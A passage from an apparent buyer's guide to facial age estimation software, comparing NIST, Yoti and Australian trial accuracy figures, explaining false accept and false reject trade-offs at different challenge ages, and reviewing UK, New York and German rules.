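|---|---|---|---|
| Indian national ID | −0.33 | +0.30 | −2.23 |
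| UTKFace (everyday photos) | −0.47 | +0.96 | −3.88 |
| AgeDB (celebrities) | −0.08 | +4.77 | −3.74 |
| CACD2000 (celebrities) | −0.91 | +5.78 | −8.82 |
| APPA-REAL (everyday photos) | +1.28 | +3.81 | −4.81 |
| MORPH2 (police mugshots) | −0.03 | +0.82 | −3.51 |
| FGNet (82 people over many years) | +1.34 | +0.97 | −14.11 |

The last figure in the FGNet row should be ignored because it comes from a single photo labelled with the wrong age. The other rows all show the same pattern, but its size varies widely. It is smallest for young people in the official photos and the mugshots, where everyone faces the camera in similar conditions. The researchers attribute the large swings in CACD2000 to the way celebrities present themselves.

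On AgeDB, the software's overall bias is close to zero, but it overestimates the age of under-20s by almost five years. Its MAE across all AgeDB photos was 4.21 years, so the formula predicts that about 6% of 17-year-olds would pass an age threshold of 25. If the full bias for under-20s applied to 17-year-olds, the prediction would be 27%.

NIST's figures show the same effect in commercial software. On average across the twelve groups, cognitec-000 estimates 17-year-olds 1.6 years too old and 20-year-olds 1.0 year too old. It is about right at 25, then estimates people too young, by 0.7 years at 30 and 1.9 years at 50.

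Adding those biases to the formula raises the predicted rates of both kinds of mistake. The predicted share of 17-year-olds who pass at 25 rises from 0.5% to 2.0%, much closer to the 2.7% that NIST measured. The formula still uses the spread of errors for people aged 18 to 24, which is wider than the spread for teenagers, so the match looks slightly closer than it should. For 30-year-olds, the predicted share who fail rises from 5.5% to 8.5%.

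A supplier can't fix this by subtracting a year or two from every estimate. That would keep out more 17-year-olds, but it would make the estimates for 30-year-olds worse. The correction has to vary with the person's true age, and the software has only an uncorrected estimate of that.

In a bank's identity check, the same tendency works against older customers. The software estimated the 61-year-old woman's age as 48, and it usually guesses too low for people her age. A bank that treats a 13-year gap as equally surprising at every age and in either direction will flag more honest older people than it expects.

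### What to ask a supplier for

The most useful thing a supplier can provide is the distribution of signed errors at each year of age. For 17-year-olds, this would show how many the software estimated one year too old, two years too old and so on, and likewise for those it estimated too young. The buyer can then count how many 17-year-olds would get in, without using a formula. At a challenge age of 25, they are the ones the software estimated at least eight years too old. If the business later considers a challenge age of 21, it can count those estimated at least four years too old.

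A supplier that won't share that much detail can instead give error rates at the challenge age the business intends to use. Athar and colleagues recommend reporting results this way. Their own system shows why, since it had an MAE of 2.94 years but classed 21% of people aged 60 and over as under 60. The figures should cover each year of age separately. For cognitec-000, the pass rate at a challenge age of 25 averages 1.4% across ages 14 to 17, about half the rate for 17-year-olds alone, who are probably the keenest to get in.

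The buyer should also ask exactly what counts as a pass. NIST's rule was to pass people whose estimated age was at or above the threshold. Unissey, a French company, gave NIST a yes-or-no version of its software that passed people only if their estimated age was above it. Because the software estimates in whole years, this effectively raised the challenge age from 25 to 26. The share of girls aged 14 to 17 who passed fell from 12.7% to 7.4%, although the age estimates were the same.

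The rates also depend on how many attempts each person gets. NIST's 2.7% for cognitec-000 is for 17-year-olds with one photo each. If the errors were completely random from one selfie to the next, a 17-year-old who could try ten times would have a 24% chance of getting in. If the errors depended only on the person's face, extra attempts would make no difference. NIST's phone video and Noah Kalina's self-portraits showed both kinds of error, so the true figure for ten attempts is between 2.7% and 24%. A supplier can measure this by testing several photos of each person.

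False reject rates are harder to find than false accept rates, according to the blog Educated Guesswork, but suppliers may well have them. Yoti provided its rates for ages 18 to 30 when the blog's author asked. At a challenge age of 20, 0.12% of 30-year-olds failed.

If a supplier will give only an MAE, the buyer can still use the formula to estimate how many adults will need a second check. The buyer should treat the formula's estimate of how many 17-year-olds will get in as a minimum, because NIST measured a higher figure for every algorithm it tested.

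## Judging a supplier's accuracy figures

The same software can get very different accuracy figures in different tests. Yoti's September 2024 model had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.2 years for 18-year-olds when Yoti tested it on its own users' selfies, and 2.63 years when NIST tested it on visa photos. Yoti (2025) reports both figures in its July white paper, and both may be correct. A buyer has to work out which test is closer to their own customers and cameras.

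### How NIST runs its test

NIST opened its evaluation to developers in September 2023 and has set no end date. Participation is free and voluntary, and each developer can submit a new version at most once every four months. Developers submit finished software, which NIST runs on photos it keeps private. The main strength of this design is that developers can't train on the test photos or leave out difficult ones.

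The first report, in May 2024, covered six algorithms and about eleven million photos. By August 2025, Hanaoka and colleagues had results for 33 algorithms on the same four sets of photos, which government agencies had taken for other purposes.

| Photos | Number | Ages | How officials took them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | 0 to 99 | At US consular offices in Mexico; some are photos of printed photos |
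| Mugshot | 1.5 million | 17 to 99 | After arrests in the US, with standard equipment |
| Application | 1.1 million | 14 to 98 | In US immigration offices, with dedicated cameras and lighting |
| Border | 2.7 million | 14 to 91 | With a webcam, in a hurry, often with the head turned or the face too dark |

NIST has only the year of birth for mugshots, so the recorded age can be wrong by up to a year, apart from any error the software makes.

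The algorithms are prototypes, so the version a business buys may not be the one NIST tested. The test also has no live capture, so nobody can retake a poor photo. NIST doesn't test disguises, make-up or attempts to fool the camera. A real system could do better than its NIST result because it can reject a blurred selfie and ask for another, or worse because it has to deal with tricks such as a 15-year-old holding up a photo of an adult.

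### What the photos do to the result

The table shows the MAE in years for three of the algorithms, for people aged 18 to 24.

| Algorithm | Mugshot | Visa | Application | Border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yoti-003 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| neurotechnology-000 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| idemia-001 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Yoti's MAE is almost twice as high on border photos as on mugshots, while the MAE of the algorithm from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology changes little. Yoti's algorithm is more accurate than Neurotechnology's on mugshots but less accurate on border photos, so a buyer who looked at only one type of photo would choose differently depending on the type. Some algorithms vary far more, such as one from Brno University of Technology that has an MAE of 2.8 years on mugshots and 10.5 on visa photos.

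The four sets contain different people as well as different kinds of photo, so the table can't separate the two effects. NIST therefore compared border and application photos of the same people, and found that algorithms did worse on the border photos. It hasn't determined how much of the loss of accuracy comes from blur, poor lighting or head angle.

Poor photos can raise the false accept rate more than they raise the MAE. Yoti's September 2024 model had a false accept rate of 7.2% on application photos and 19.0% on border photos at a challenge age of 25, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*.

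In border photos of the same travellers with and without glasses, four of the six algorithms in NIST's 2024 report made larger errors when people wore them. Some errors were overestimates and others underestimates, so a site can't correct for glasses by adding or subtracting a year. Application photos show nobody in glasses because, according to NIST, officials had people take them off, so a good result on those photos doesn't show how accurate the software is for customers who keep theirs on. Yoti reports that glasses "do not usually present a problem" for its software, but gives no figures. A site can easily ask users to take them off.

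Software sometimes returns no age, which NIST calls a failure to process. Most algorithms in its tests almost never fail this way, but jumio-000, from the US company Jumio, failed on 4.3% of the border photos of 18- to 24-year-olds, or about 10,000 pictures. The MAE excludes these failures, so software that returns no age for difficult photos can look more accurate than software that returns an age for every photo. People who get no estimate still need another way to prove their age.

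### Why several suppliers can all be first

Hanaoka and colleagues found "no uniformly superior algorithm", so different suppliers can lead on different measures. After NIST's July 2025 update, Yoti had the lowest mean absolute error for ages 13 to 16, and Idemia had the lowest false accept rate at a challenge age of 25. Cognitec announced that it had the best average rank across both sexes and six regions of birth, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*.

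In March 2026, ROC advertised itself as first in the world for MAE on mugshots, counting only each supplier's latest submission. In July, Bynn Intelligence (2026) announced that it ranked first for "true positive rate" at ages 13 to 16. An algorithm that ranks first can still perform poorly. In October 2024, the algorithm with the lowest MAE at those ages had a true positive rate of only 57%, Biometric Update reported.

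A supplier's lead can also be too small to matter. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that Dermalog, a German newcomer, had the lowest false accept rate at a challenge age of 25 in NIST's update of 15 May 2026, at 1.7%. The margin of error was plus or minus one percentage point, so a rival measured at 2% might be just as good. Another newcomer, Entrust's Onfido algorithm, had the lowest false reject rate for women that NIST had yet recorded, at 6.0%.

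Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining facial age estimation* that NIST updated its results again on 29 July 2026. But most of the article's accuracy figures come from the 2024 report, which covered six algorithms, and developers have since replaced several of them. A recent article or sales brochure may well contain old results, so a buyer should look for the algorithm's number and submission date.

Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, attributes changes in the algorithms' rank to the weight given to each age, the mix of people, the image resolution and the threshold. A buyer can use the same four factors to choose which ranking to rely on. An adult website should look for figures on false accepts among 17-year-olds, measured at its own challenge age and on pictures similar to selfies. Most rankings that suppliers advertise cover people under about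 30, so they are of little use to a bank that wants to know how often the software will misjudge a 61-year-old.

Banks should also check that an accuracy figure applies to the function they are buying. Hanaoka reports a test in which five algorithms were also given an earlier photo of the same person and the person's age when it was taken. All five became more accurate, and Idemia's MAE fell from 3.02 to 1.99 years. A bank has an earlier photo in the customer's passport, but using it this way assumes that the photo and the date of birth belong together, which is part of what the bank is trying to check.

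### Yoti's own tests

Yoti's white paper gives a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.1 years for ages 13 to 17, 2.1 for ages 18 to 24 and 2.4 for ages 6 to 70 overall. The test used 118,403 images, most of them of Yoti app users whose ages the company had confirmed from government documents. Yoti kept these images separate from the millions it used for training.

The paper is more detailed than a typical brochure. It gives the MAE for every year of age and the false accept rate at a range of challenge ages. But Yoti chose the images and ran the test, and outsiders can't repeat it because the images are private.

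It also contains a mistake that a careful buyer could catch. The text gives an MAE of 2.0 years for women and 1.9 for men, which can't be right if the overall figure is 2.4. The table gives 2.5 and 2.3. The lower pair matches the standard deviations on the next page, so someone probably copied the wrong row.

### The Australian trial

Before Australia set a minimum age for social media, its government paid for a trial of the available age-checking technology. The results on age estimation are in Part D of the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025). The Scheme, a British company that tests and certifies age checks, examined 13 suppliers' products, most of which were in use or nearly ready for use. It combined laboratory-style tests with school trials, mystery shoppers, interviews and a review of each supplier's claims about its product.

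The Scheme concluded that independent testing generally supported the suppliers' claims. The best of the 13 systems had an MAE of 1.3 to 1.5 years, but a buyer shouldn't assume that the others came close.

The samples were also small by NIST's standards. The report gives the number of facial image tests as 27,457 in one place and 28,514 in another. Either total averages a little over 2,000 tests per supplier, across all ages. That is enough to estimate an MAE but probably not to measure rare errors. If a product had 100 tests on 17-year-olds, for example, two more false accepts would raise its false accept rate from 1% to 3%.

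Another headline result is hard to interpret. Most systems achieved a "true positive rate" of at least 92% for the 18-plus limit "when estimated age ≥ 19". This could mean either that at least 92% of adults passed when the challenge age was 19, or that at least 92% of the people estimated at 19 or over were adults, in which case up to 8% of those admitted were children. A buyer would need the underlying counts to know which.

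The Scheme is less independent than NIST because it presumably depends on fees from companies that want their products certified. But it doesn't oversell the technology in its report. It says that expecting age estimation to enforce an exact age limit, without either accepting errors or adding a buffer and a second check, is a "fundamental misunderstanding".

### Why Yoti's figure is lower than NIST's

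Part of the gap comes from comparing different ages. Yoti's headline figure of 1.1 years is for ages 13 to 17, and NIST's figure of 2.63 years is for 18-year-olds. But a large gap remains when the ages match, as the two results for 18-year-olds show. For ages 13 to 16, the figures for each year of age in Yoti's white paper average 1.2 years, while NIST measured about 2.0 years for the version Yoti submitted in July 2025.

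Yoti attributes the difference to its better pictures. Its app takes a close-up of 720 by 800 pixels and checks the lighting and the position of the face, while NIST's visa photos are 252 by 300. The Age Verification Providers Association, a suppliers' trade body, agrees that NIST's images make the software look less accurate than it is in practice.

Some independent evidence supports this. In October 2024, the Age Check Certification Scheme tested the same Yoti model on pictures from a mobile device and measured an MAE of 1.1 years for 18-year-olds, according to Yoti. NIST has also begun to sort its mugshots by the number of pixels between the eyes, a measure of how much detail the face contains. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* cites Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, on the results for the more detailed mugshots, where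 Yoti's newer model, yoti-004, had an MAE of 1.71 years for white men aged 18 to 30. In Yoti's own tests of its earlier model, the yearly figures for men of those ages with the lightest skin average about 1.8, so the gap has disappeared for this group.

The other explanation is that Yoti's test pictures are too much like its training pictures. Yoti took the test pictures from its users "in the same manner as the training data". Keeping the two sets apart means the software can't score well just by memorising its training pictures, but both sets contain the same kinds of people, photographed with the same app. The software may do worse on people who are rare among Yoti's users, since Yoti reports that its error for each group correlates strongly with how well the training data represents that group. NIST's visa photos come from applicants in Mexico, who may well be scarce in the training data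 of a British app.

The mugshot result suggests that picture quality explains much of the gap for young white men. It doesn't show whether the same is true for children, because the mugshots start at age 17, or for groups that Yoti's training data covers less well. In April 2025, Hanaoka announced plans for a high-resolution image set with people aged 14 and over, which would be a much better test. Until those results exist, a site with an age limit of 16 should treat the 1.1-year figure as the software's accuracy on good selfies from people like Yoti's users.

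The choice of test matters even more for false accepts. Yoti's figures imply that about 13 in every 10,000 people aged 17 would pass at a challenge age of 25. NIST measured 670 in every 10,000 for yoti-003 on application photos, about fifty times as many. The true rate for a particular website is probably somewhere between the two.

### Evidence from shops and live services

In 2022, the British supermarkets Asda, Morrisons, Tesco and the Co-op tried Yoti's technology at self-checkouts in a Home Office scheme. About 99,800 shoppers used either facial age estimation or a digital identity app, and the shops identified no underage sales. Two of the supermarkets also sent in test customers aged 18 and 19, and the system correctly stopped all of them for a further check, because the challenge age was 25. These results come from Yoti's summary of a report by a retailers' group.

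The trial is good evidence that the system can work at a busy checkout, but it doesn't provide a false accept rate, because the total mixes two methods and the test customers were all adults. "No underage sales identified" is also weaker than it sounds, because if the software estimated a 17-year-old's age as 26, the sale would go through without an ID check and nobody would have a reason to record it.

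Online age gates have the same problem, because a site learns the true age of people it sends to a document check but not of those it admits based on their face alone. It can therefore count many of its false rejects but almost none of its false accepts. Asking a random sample of admitted users for a document would help only a little, since the 17-year-olds among them would be the most likely to refuse. To measure its false accept rate, a site has to recruit teenagers of known age, with their parents' consent where necessary, and have them try to get in with their own phones.

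This makes official statistics less informative than they might seem. Australia's minimum age took effect in December 2025, four months after the trial report, so the trial can't show how well the platforms are enforcing it. Counts of completed checks or closed accounts measure how much checking a platform does, but not how many under-16s it has mistaken for adults or how many adults it has wrongly locked out. Academic research has concentrated on other questions. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 publications on age checks for children, of which 25 dealt with accuracy, error or fairness, compared with 52 on rights and access.

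A bank is in a much better position, because it has a date of birth for every customer. If data protection law allows, it can run the software on selfies it already holds and calculate the errors for its own customers at each age. Yoti does something similar in its identity checking service, comparing the estimate from a selfie with the age on the document. The bank should include customers whom it flagged and later cleared, because leaving them out would remove the largest errors from the results, including the 13-year error for the 61-year-old woman.

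### What certification establishes

NIST's evaluation is not a certification programme and sets no minimum accuracy, so a supplier can come last and still truthfully say that NIST has tested its software. If a supplier calls its age estimation "NIST certified" because of this test, the buyer should ask what that means.

The main international standard for age checks, ISO/IEC 27566, has several parts. Part 1 sets out a framework, including definitions, and the Australian trial used it to assess how products work and protect privacy. Part 3 covers benchmarking. A certificate under Part 1 is therefore evidence that an assessor examined the product against that framework, but a website can't use it to work out how many 17-year-olds will get past its challenge age.

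Ma and colleagues explain that the standard also distinguishes between the organisation that sets the age requirement, the provider that checks the age and the business that acts on the result. A certificate for the provider doesn't necessarily cover what the business does with its product. A website could buy certified software, set the challenge age at 18 and offer no second check. It would admit many 17-year-olds and refuse young-looking adults such as Luke, who would have no other way to prove their age.

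Another standard, IEEE 2089.1, rates age-checking methods on a common scale of assurance. According to Ma and colleagues, it ranks whole methods without separating the steps within them. A buyer therefore can't use it to tell whether errors come from the camera, the estimate or the final decision.

Some certificates have nothing to do with age estimation. Of 11 suppliers in the Australian trial, seven were certified under ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security. It is reasonable to expect this of a company that handles people's selfies, but a company could be certified even if its age estimates were inaccurate.

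An approval may also apply to an older version of the software. Germany's regulator for the protection of minors in the media approved Yoti's age estimation in November 2021, and Yoti has repeatedly retrained its model since. The newer versions are probably better, but the buyer should ask which version each certificate or approval covers and request the test report it was based on.

### A checklist for reading a claim

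Yoti's white paper opens with the claim that its software correctly estimates 99.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds as under 21. Five questions help a buyer judge a claim like this.

- Which ages does it cover? This one averages five years of age. The overall error rate is 0.7%, but among 17-year-olds it is almost 2%.
- What images did the test use? These were mostly selfies from Yoti's app. A shop with a cheap camera above the till should ask for results from a similar camera.
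- What was the threshold, and what counted as a success? The threshold here is 21, and a "true positive" is a child whom the software correctly places below it. Later in the same paper, a true positive is an adult whom the software correctly places over 18. Neither the 99.3% nor the threshold shows how many adults the gate would stop.
- How many people got no estimate? Yoti reports success for 99% of phone users who submit a picture. The other 1% would be 10,000 people on a site with a million visitors, and anyone who gave up before submitting a picture is not in the count.
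- Who ran the test and chose the images? Yoti did both. NIST tested the version that Yoti submitted that month on immigration photos, with a slightly stricter threshold of 22 and more weight on the older teenagers, and 4.8% of the under-18s passed.

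## Choosing the challenge age

A business that runs an age gate usually can't improve the software, but it can choose the challenge age. A higher challenge age keeps out more children but sends more adults to a fallback check. No challenge age can keep out every child without sending some adults to that check, because the software will always estimate some 17-year-olds to be older than some adults.

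### NIST's two measures

NIST measures both sides of this trade-off as "ineffectiveness", the share of under-age people who get past the gate, and "inconvenience", the share of adults it stops. Hanaoka and colleagues give these figures for regula-000, an algorithm Regula submitted in July 2025, using application photos and a legal age of 18.

| Challenge age | Ineffectiveness | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|
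| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% |

On these figures, raising the challenge age from 22 to 25 keeps out most of the remaining children, and raising it beyond 28 keeps out almost no more. But both columns are averages over people of different ages, and the figures in the first column are too low.

To calculate ineffectiveness, NIST weights each age by its share of the population and by how likely people of that age are to try to get in. Its example assumes that 60% of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds would. NIST calls this model ad hoc and expects local analysts to replace it.

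The formula printed in the report reverses the weighting described in the text and gives the most weight to the youngest. The published results match the formula. For viante-000, the reversed weights give NIST's figure of 12.8%, while the weights described in the text would give about 32%. For regula-000, the weights described in the text raise ineffectiveness from 0.3% to about 1.9% at a challenge age of 25, and from 0.1% to about 0.4% at 28. NIST's figure of 4.8% for yoti-003 at a challenge age of 22 also uses the reversed weights. At least 10% of 17-year-olds passed at that setting.

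NIST's measure of inconvenience counts every age from 18 to 71 equally, so the result mostly reflects how much of that range lies below the challenge age. A service whose customers are mainly in their twenties will stop a much larger share of them than NIST reports.

NIST considered giving less weight to adults between the legal age and the challenge age because they might expect to be asked for proof. It decided against this because the gap between the two ages exists only to make up for imperfect software. That seems right, since a 19-year-old has to go through the fallback check whether or not she expected it.

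### Most false accepts are just below the limit

The rates for each year of age are more useful than either average. These are the shares of children who passed on application photos.

| Algorithm and challenge age | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| regula-000 at 25 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| regula-000 at 28 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| yoti-003 at 25 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
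| yoti-003 at 28 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| roc-000 at 25 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 10.3% |
| roc-000 at 28 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.3% |

If equal numbers of each age tried to get past regula-000 at a challenge age of 25, 17-year-olds would make up 59% of the under-18s who succeeded. If older teenagers were more likely to try, as NIST assumes, the share would be 83%. A business can therefore meet a seemingly strict target for under-18s as a whole and still let in many 17-year-olds, so it should set a separate target for them.

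NIST also lists the lowest challenge age at which each algorithm meets a given target. For 17-year-olds, some of the results are:

| Algorithm | Below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| regula-000 | 22 | 23 | 26 |
| idemia-002 | 22 | 23 | 26 |
| yoti-003 | 24 | 26 | 30 |
| roc-000 | 26 | 27 | 30 |
| dermalog-002 | 27 | 28 | 32 |

None of the 33 algorithms kept the rate below 1% at a challenge age of 25. At 21, the most common choice among the services Ofcom examined, all 33 would have let in at least 10% of 17-year-olds. The rates are probably lower on good phone selfies, but a site that has chosen 21 needs its own evidence that they are.

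The same table covers other legal ages. To keep false accepts below 5%, regula-000 needs a challenge age of 21 for 15-year-olds and 27 for 20-year-olds. NIST suggests as a rough guide that raising the legal age and the challenge age by the same number of years leaves the false accept rate about the same. This holds for roc-000, which passes 10.3% of 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25 and 10.0% of 20-year-olds at 28, but not for neurotechnology-000, whose corresponding rates are 35% and 19%.

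A five-year buffer is less practical when the legal age is 16, because most people aged 16 to 20 then need a fallback check, and the youngest of them are the least likely to have an identity document. Educated Guesswork adds that estimates aren't precise enough to enforce separate limits at 16 and 18 on the same service.

### An example with 100,000 adults

The effect on adults depends on how old they are. This example uses a young audience and makes four assumptions:

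- The applicants have the age mix that Educated Guesswork gives for Pornhub's visitors: 31% are 18 to 24, 30% are 25 to 34, and 39% are older.
- Ages are spread evenly within each group, and everyone is halfway between two birthdays.
- The software has a mean absolute error of 2.5 years and no bias, and its errors follow the normal-error formula.
- Everyone gets one attempt, and nobody gives up before taking a selfie.

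| Age | Applicants | Stopped at 21 | Stopped at 25 | Stopped at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 31,000 | 13,900 (45%) | 25,500 (82%) | 29,800 (96%) |
| 25 to 34 | 30,000 | 400 (1%) | 3,700 (12%) | 9,800 (33%) |
| 35 and over | 39,000 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All (rounded) | 100,000 | 14,300 | 29,300 | 39,600 |

The bottom row also gives the number of fallback checks if everyone who fails takes one. At a challenge age of 25, the site stops 29% of its adult applicants, more than twice the 12.6% for regula-000 with NIST's even spread of ages. With the older audience that Educated Guesswork gives for Facebook, the site would stop about 16%. Real software would probably let through a few more 18- to 20-year-olds than the formula predicts and stop a few more people in their thirties.

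Suppose that 1,000 people aged 17 also try to get in and the software performs like cognitec-000, which has the same mean absolute error. NIST's figures imply that at least 100 of them would pass at a challenge age of 21, compared with 27 at 25 and 6 at 28. Raising the challenge age from 21 to 25 would keep out at least 73 more 17-year-olds and stop 15,000 more adults, which is at most about 200 adults for each 17-year-old. Raising it from 25 to 28 would keep out 21 more and stop another 10,300 adults, or about 490 for each. Whether the trade-off is worth it depends on what is behind the gate and how much trouble the fallback check causes.

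Better software would reduce the number of fallback checks only if the business also lowered the challenge age. With the challenge age kept at 25, halving the mean absolute error would increase the number of adults stopped from about 29,300 to 30,100.

### Yoti's false rejects at a challenge age of 20

Yoti gave false reject rates for its software to Eric Rescorla, who writes Educated Guesswork. At a challenge age of 20, the software stopped more than a third of 18-year-olds and 0.12% of 30-year-olds. Rescorla assumed that the rate stayed at 0.12% for everyone over 30. The figures come from the supplier, but as the example above suggests, nearly all the rejections are among the youngest adults.

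The overall rejection rates that Rescorla calculated from this data, 6.9% for Facebook and 13.5% for Pornhub, are probably too high. Given the two sites' age mixes, they imply that about 42% of 18- to 24-year-olds fail. But Rescorla also calls the error rate above age 20 trivial, so almost everyone aged 18, 19 or 20 would have to fail, even though many 20-year-olds should pass at a challenge age of 20.

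About 9% of American adults have no valid driving licence, but among 18-year-olds the share is more than a third. Rescorla estimates that around 20% of 18-year-olds would fail both the facial age check and the licence check, if looking young and lacking a licence are unrelated. Raising the challenge age increases that share. With a challenge age of 25, regula-000 stops 96% of 18-year-olds, so nearly everyone of that age without a licence would be unable to get in unless the site accepted some other proof.

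### What the rules require

The UK sets a general standard, New York limits the false accept rate, and Germany's regulator sets a buffer for a particular product.

The UK's "highly effective" standard requires checks that leave children "not normally able to encounter" pornography, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate or a challenge age. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* argues that the phrase needs clear statistical limits and reports that Ofcom has the task of refining its definition.

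New York's Attorney General released the final rules for the SAFE for Kids Act on 28 July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026). They apply to social media platforms that want to give users personalised feeds or send them notifications at night. The table compares the rules' limits with NIST's results at a challenge age of 25, giving ages 14 and 15 equal weight.

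| Age | New York's maximum | regula-000 | yoti-003 | roc-000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% | – | – | – |
| 8 to 13 | 1% | – | – | – |
| 14 to 15 | 2% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 16 | 8% | 1.2% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| 17 | 15% | 2.4% | 6.7% | 10.3% |

The limit for ages 14 and 15 is harder to meet than the 15% limit for 17-year-olds. At a challenge age of 25, 18 of the 33 algorithms NIST tested exceed the limit for ages 14 and 15, while seven exceed the one for 17-year-olds. A platform using regula-000 could meet all three limits for teenagers aged 14 and over at a challenge age of 24, and perhaps lower. NIST's application photos include nobody under 14, so they can't show whether the software would meet the two limits for younger children.

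The NYC Health Department (2025) welcomed the tiers in its comments on the draft but worried that false accept rates might differ widely by sex, ethnicity and image quality. Tiers make sense because a 17-year-old is harder to tell from an adult than a 10-year-old is, and less vulnerable. But an adult website shouldn't use the 15% figure, because mistakes in either direction matter more on a site that shows pornography. ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) explains that a 17-year-old who gets past New York's check sees a personalised feed, and an adult who fails it can still use the platform without one.

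An accredited third party must test and certify each method every year. ACCS, the certifier behind the Australian trial, describes how this will work in *Implementation of the New York SAFE for Kids Act* (2026), issued a week before the final rules. A product has to meet a recognised standard, such as ISO/IEC 27566, as well as the accuracy limits. Suppliers that already hold a certificate can apply to extend it. ACCS says it is the only accredited body offering certification to these standards, so platforms that apply late may not get a result before January.

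The tests must also measure false rejects, but the rules set no maximum for them. Tech Policy Press's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* criticises the lack of a maximum because it gives platforms a reason to choose methods that turn away more adults. A platform can meet every limit by setting the challenge age at 35.

The limits also exclude inconclusive results. A platform can presume that a user is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it has no other knowledge that the user is a minor. A platform with a very wide decision band could therefore admit teenagers who are not counted in its false accept rate. Certification reports have to state how often results are inconclusive, which should make this easier to spot, but neither these reports nor the platforms' own evaluations have to be public.

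Germany's Commission for the Protection of Minors in the Media (KJM) reviews individual products. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), it accepts software that estimates age from a live camera image in place of a face-to-face check against a document, provided the software also gives a reliability score. The internet industry association eco (2026) lists facial age estimation among the methods assessed positively in Germany and names Yoti as an example.

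When the KJM first approved Yoti's software in 2021, it required a five-year buffer, as Biometric Update's *Yoti Facial Age Estimation receives regulator approval in Germany for online services* reported. Users had to look 21 for content with an age limit of 16, and 23 for content with a limit of 18. The KJM has since cut the buffer for adult content to three years, lowering the challenge age to 21. In *German regulator KJM cuts buffer for Yoti’s Facial Age Estimation*, Yoti's Prendergast attributes the decision to better accuracy, citing tests by NIST and others and Yoti's July 2025 white paper.

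Prendergast says that only 0.6% of 13- to 17-year-olds would pass with a challenge age of 21, though the white paper's figure for 17-year-olds alone is almost 2%. On NIST's application photos, the version Yoti submitted that month would let in at least 10% of 17-year-olds at the same challenge age. The lower buffer is reasonable if Yoti's selfies are as much better than NIST's photos as the company believes, but NIST's results alone don't support it.

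The three-year buffer isn't a general German rule. AgeVerif, another supplier, says the KJM's positive review of its product refers to an age limit of 25. A site that switches supplier can't assume that its old challenge age is still acceptable.

### A fixed number or an open standard

A fixed buffer is the easiest rule to follow and to check, since an inspector only has to look at one setting. But how well the same buffer protects minors varies widely between products. At a challenge age of 25, the share of 17-year-olds who passed in NIST's tests ranged from 1.9% to 52%, depending on the software. A buffer makes sense only if the regulator tests the product, as the KJM does, and reviews its decision when the supplier releases a new version.

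A limit on the false accept rate avoids this problem. More accurate software lets a platform use a lower challenge age and stop fewer adults, which gives the platform a reason to buy it. But the measured rate depends on the test, as the fifty-fold gap between NIST's and Yoti's figures for 17-year-olds showed. A regulator that sets a limit therefore also needs to specify the test photos, or at least require ones that resemble what users will submit.

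An open standard can adapt as the software improves and can cover the whole system, including tricks unrelated to estimated age. New York has tried to set a number for these tricks too, requiring methods to detect at least 98% of attempts to get round the check. Rescorla and Tech Policy Press object that the rate depends on which tricks the tester tries. A product could pass by catching 98 out of 100 crude attempts and still miss the trick that most teenagers use.

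The drawback of an open standard is that businesses have to guess what will satisfy the regulator. Cautious businesses will set a high challenge age, while less cautious ones can set it at 21 and claim to be "highly effective" until someone proves otherwise.

On balance, New York's approach is the most useful of the three for age estimation, because a business can test its software against the limits before launch. It would be better if it also limited the share of adults who can't get in by any route, which would protect people like Luke without weakening the gate. Tech Policy Press also recommends standards for the whole set of methods a platform offers. Limiting false rejects by the facial estimate alone would be a mistake, because it would push platforms towards a low challenge age even if nearly everyone who failed could get in by another route a minute later.

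### How to set it

The business should first decide how many children it is willing to let in by mistake, then work out how many adults it will have to check.

1. Fix the highest tolerable false accept rate. It should be for the oldest excluded age, usually 17, with stricter limits for younger children. If the law sets a limit, the business can be stricter. It should write the figure down before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to choose one that its current software happens to meet.

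2. Find the challenge age on held-out data, meaning pictures of people of known age that nobody has used to train the software. The pictures should come from the same kinds of camera as the customers' selfies, and each person should get as many attempts as the real gate allows. The business can use half of the people to find the lowest challenge age that meets the limit, and the other half to confirm it. Small samples can mislead. If none of 300 people aged 17 pass, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. If 10 out of 1,000 pass, it could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The top of that range should be below the limit.

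3. Count the adults who will fail, using the ages of the service's own customers. If the limit is 5% of 17-year-olds, NIST's results point to a challenge age of 23 for regula-000 and 27 for roc-000. With the young audience in the example, that means about 22,000 fallback checks per 100,000 adults for the first and 36,000 for the second. The difference may be worth more than any difference in the price of the software.

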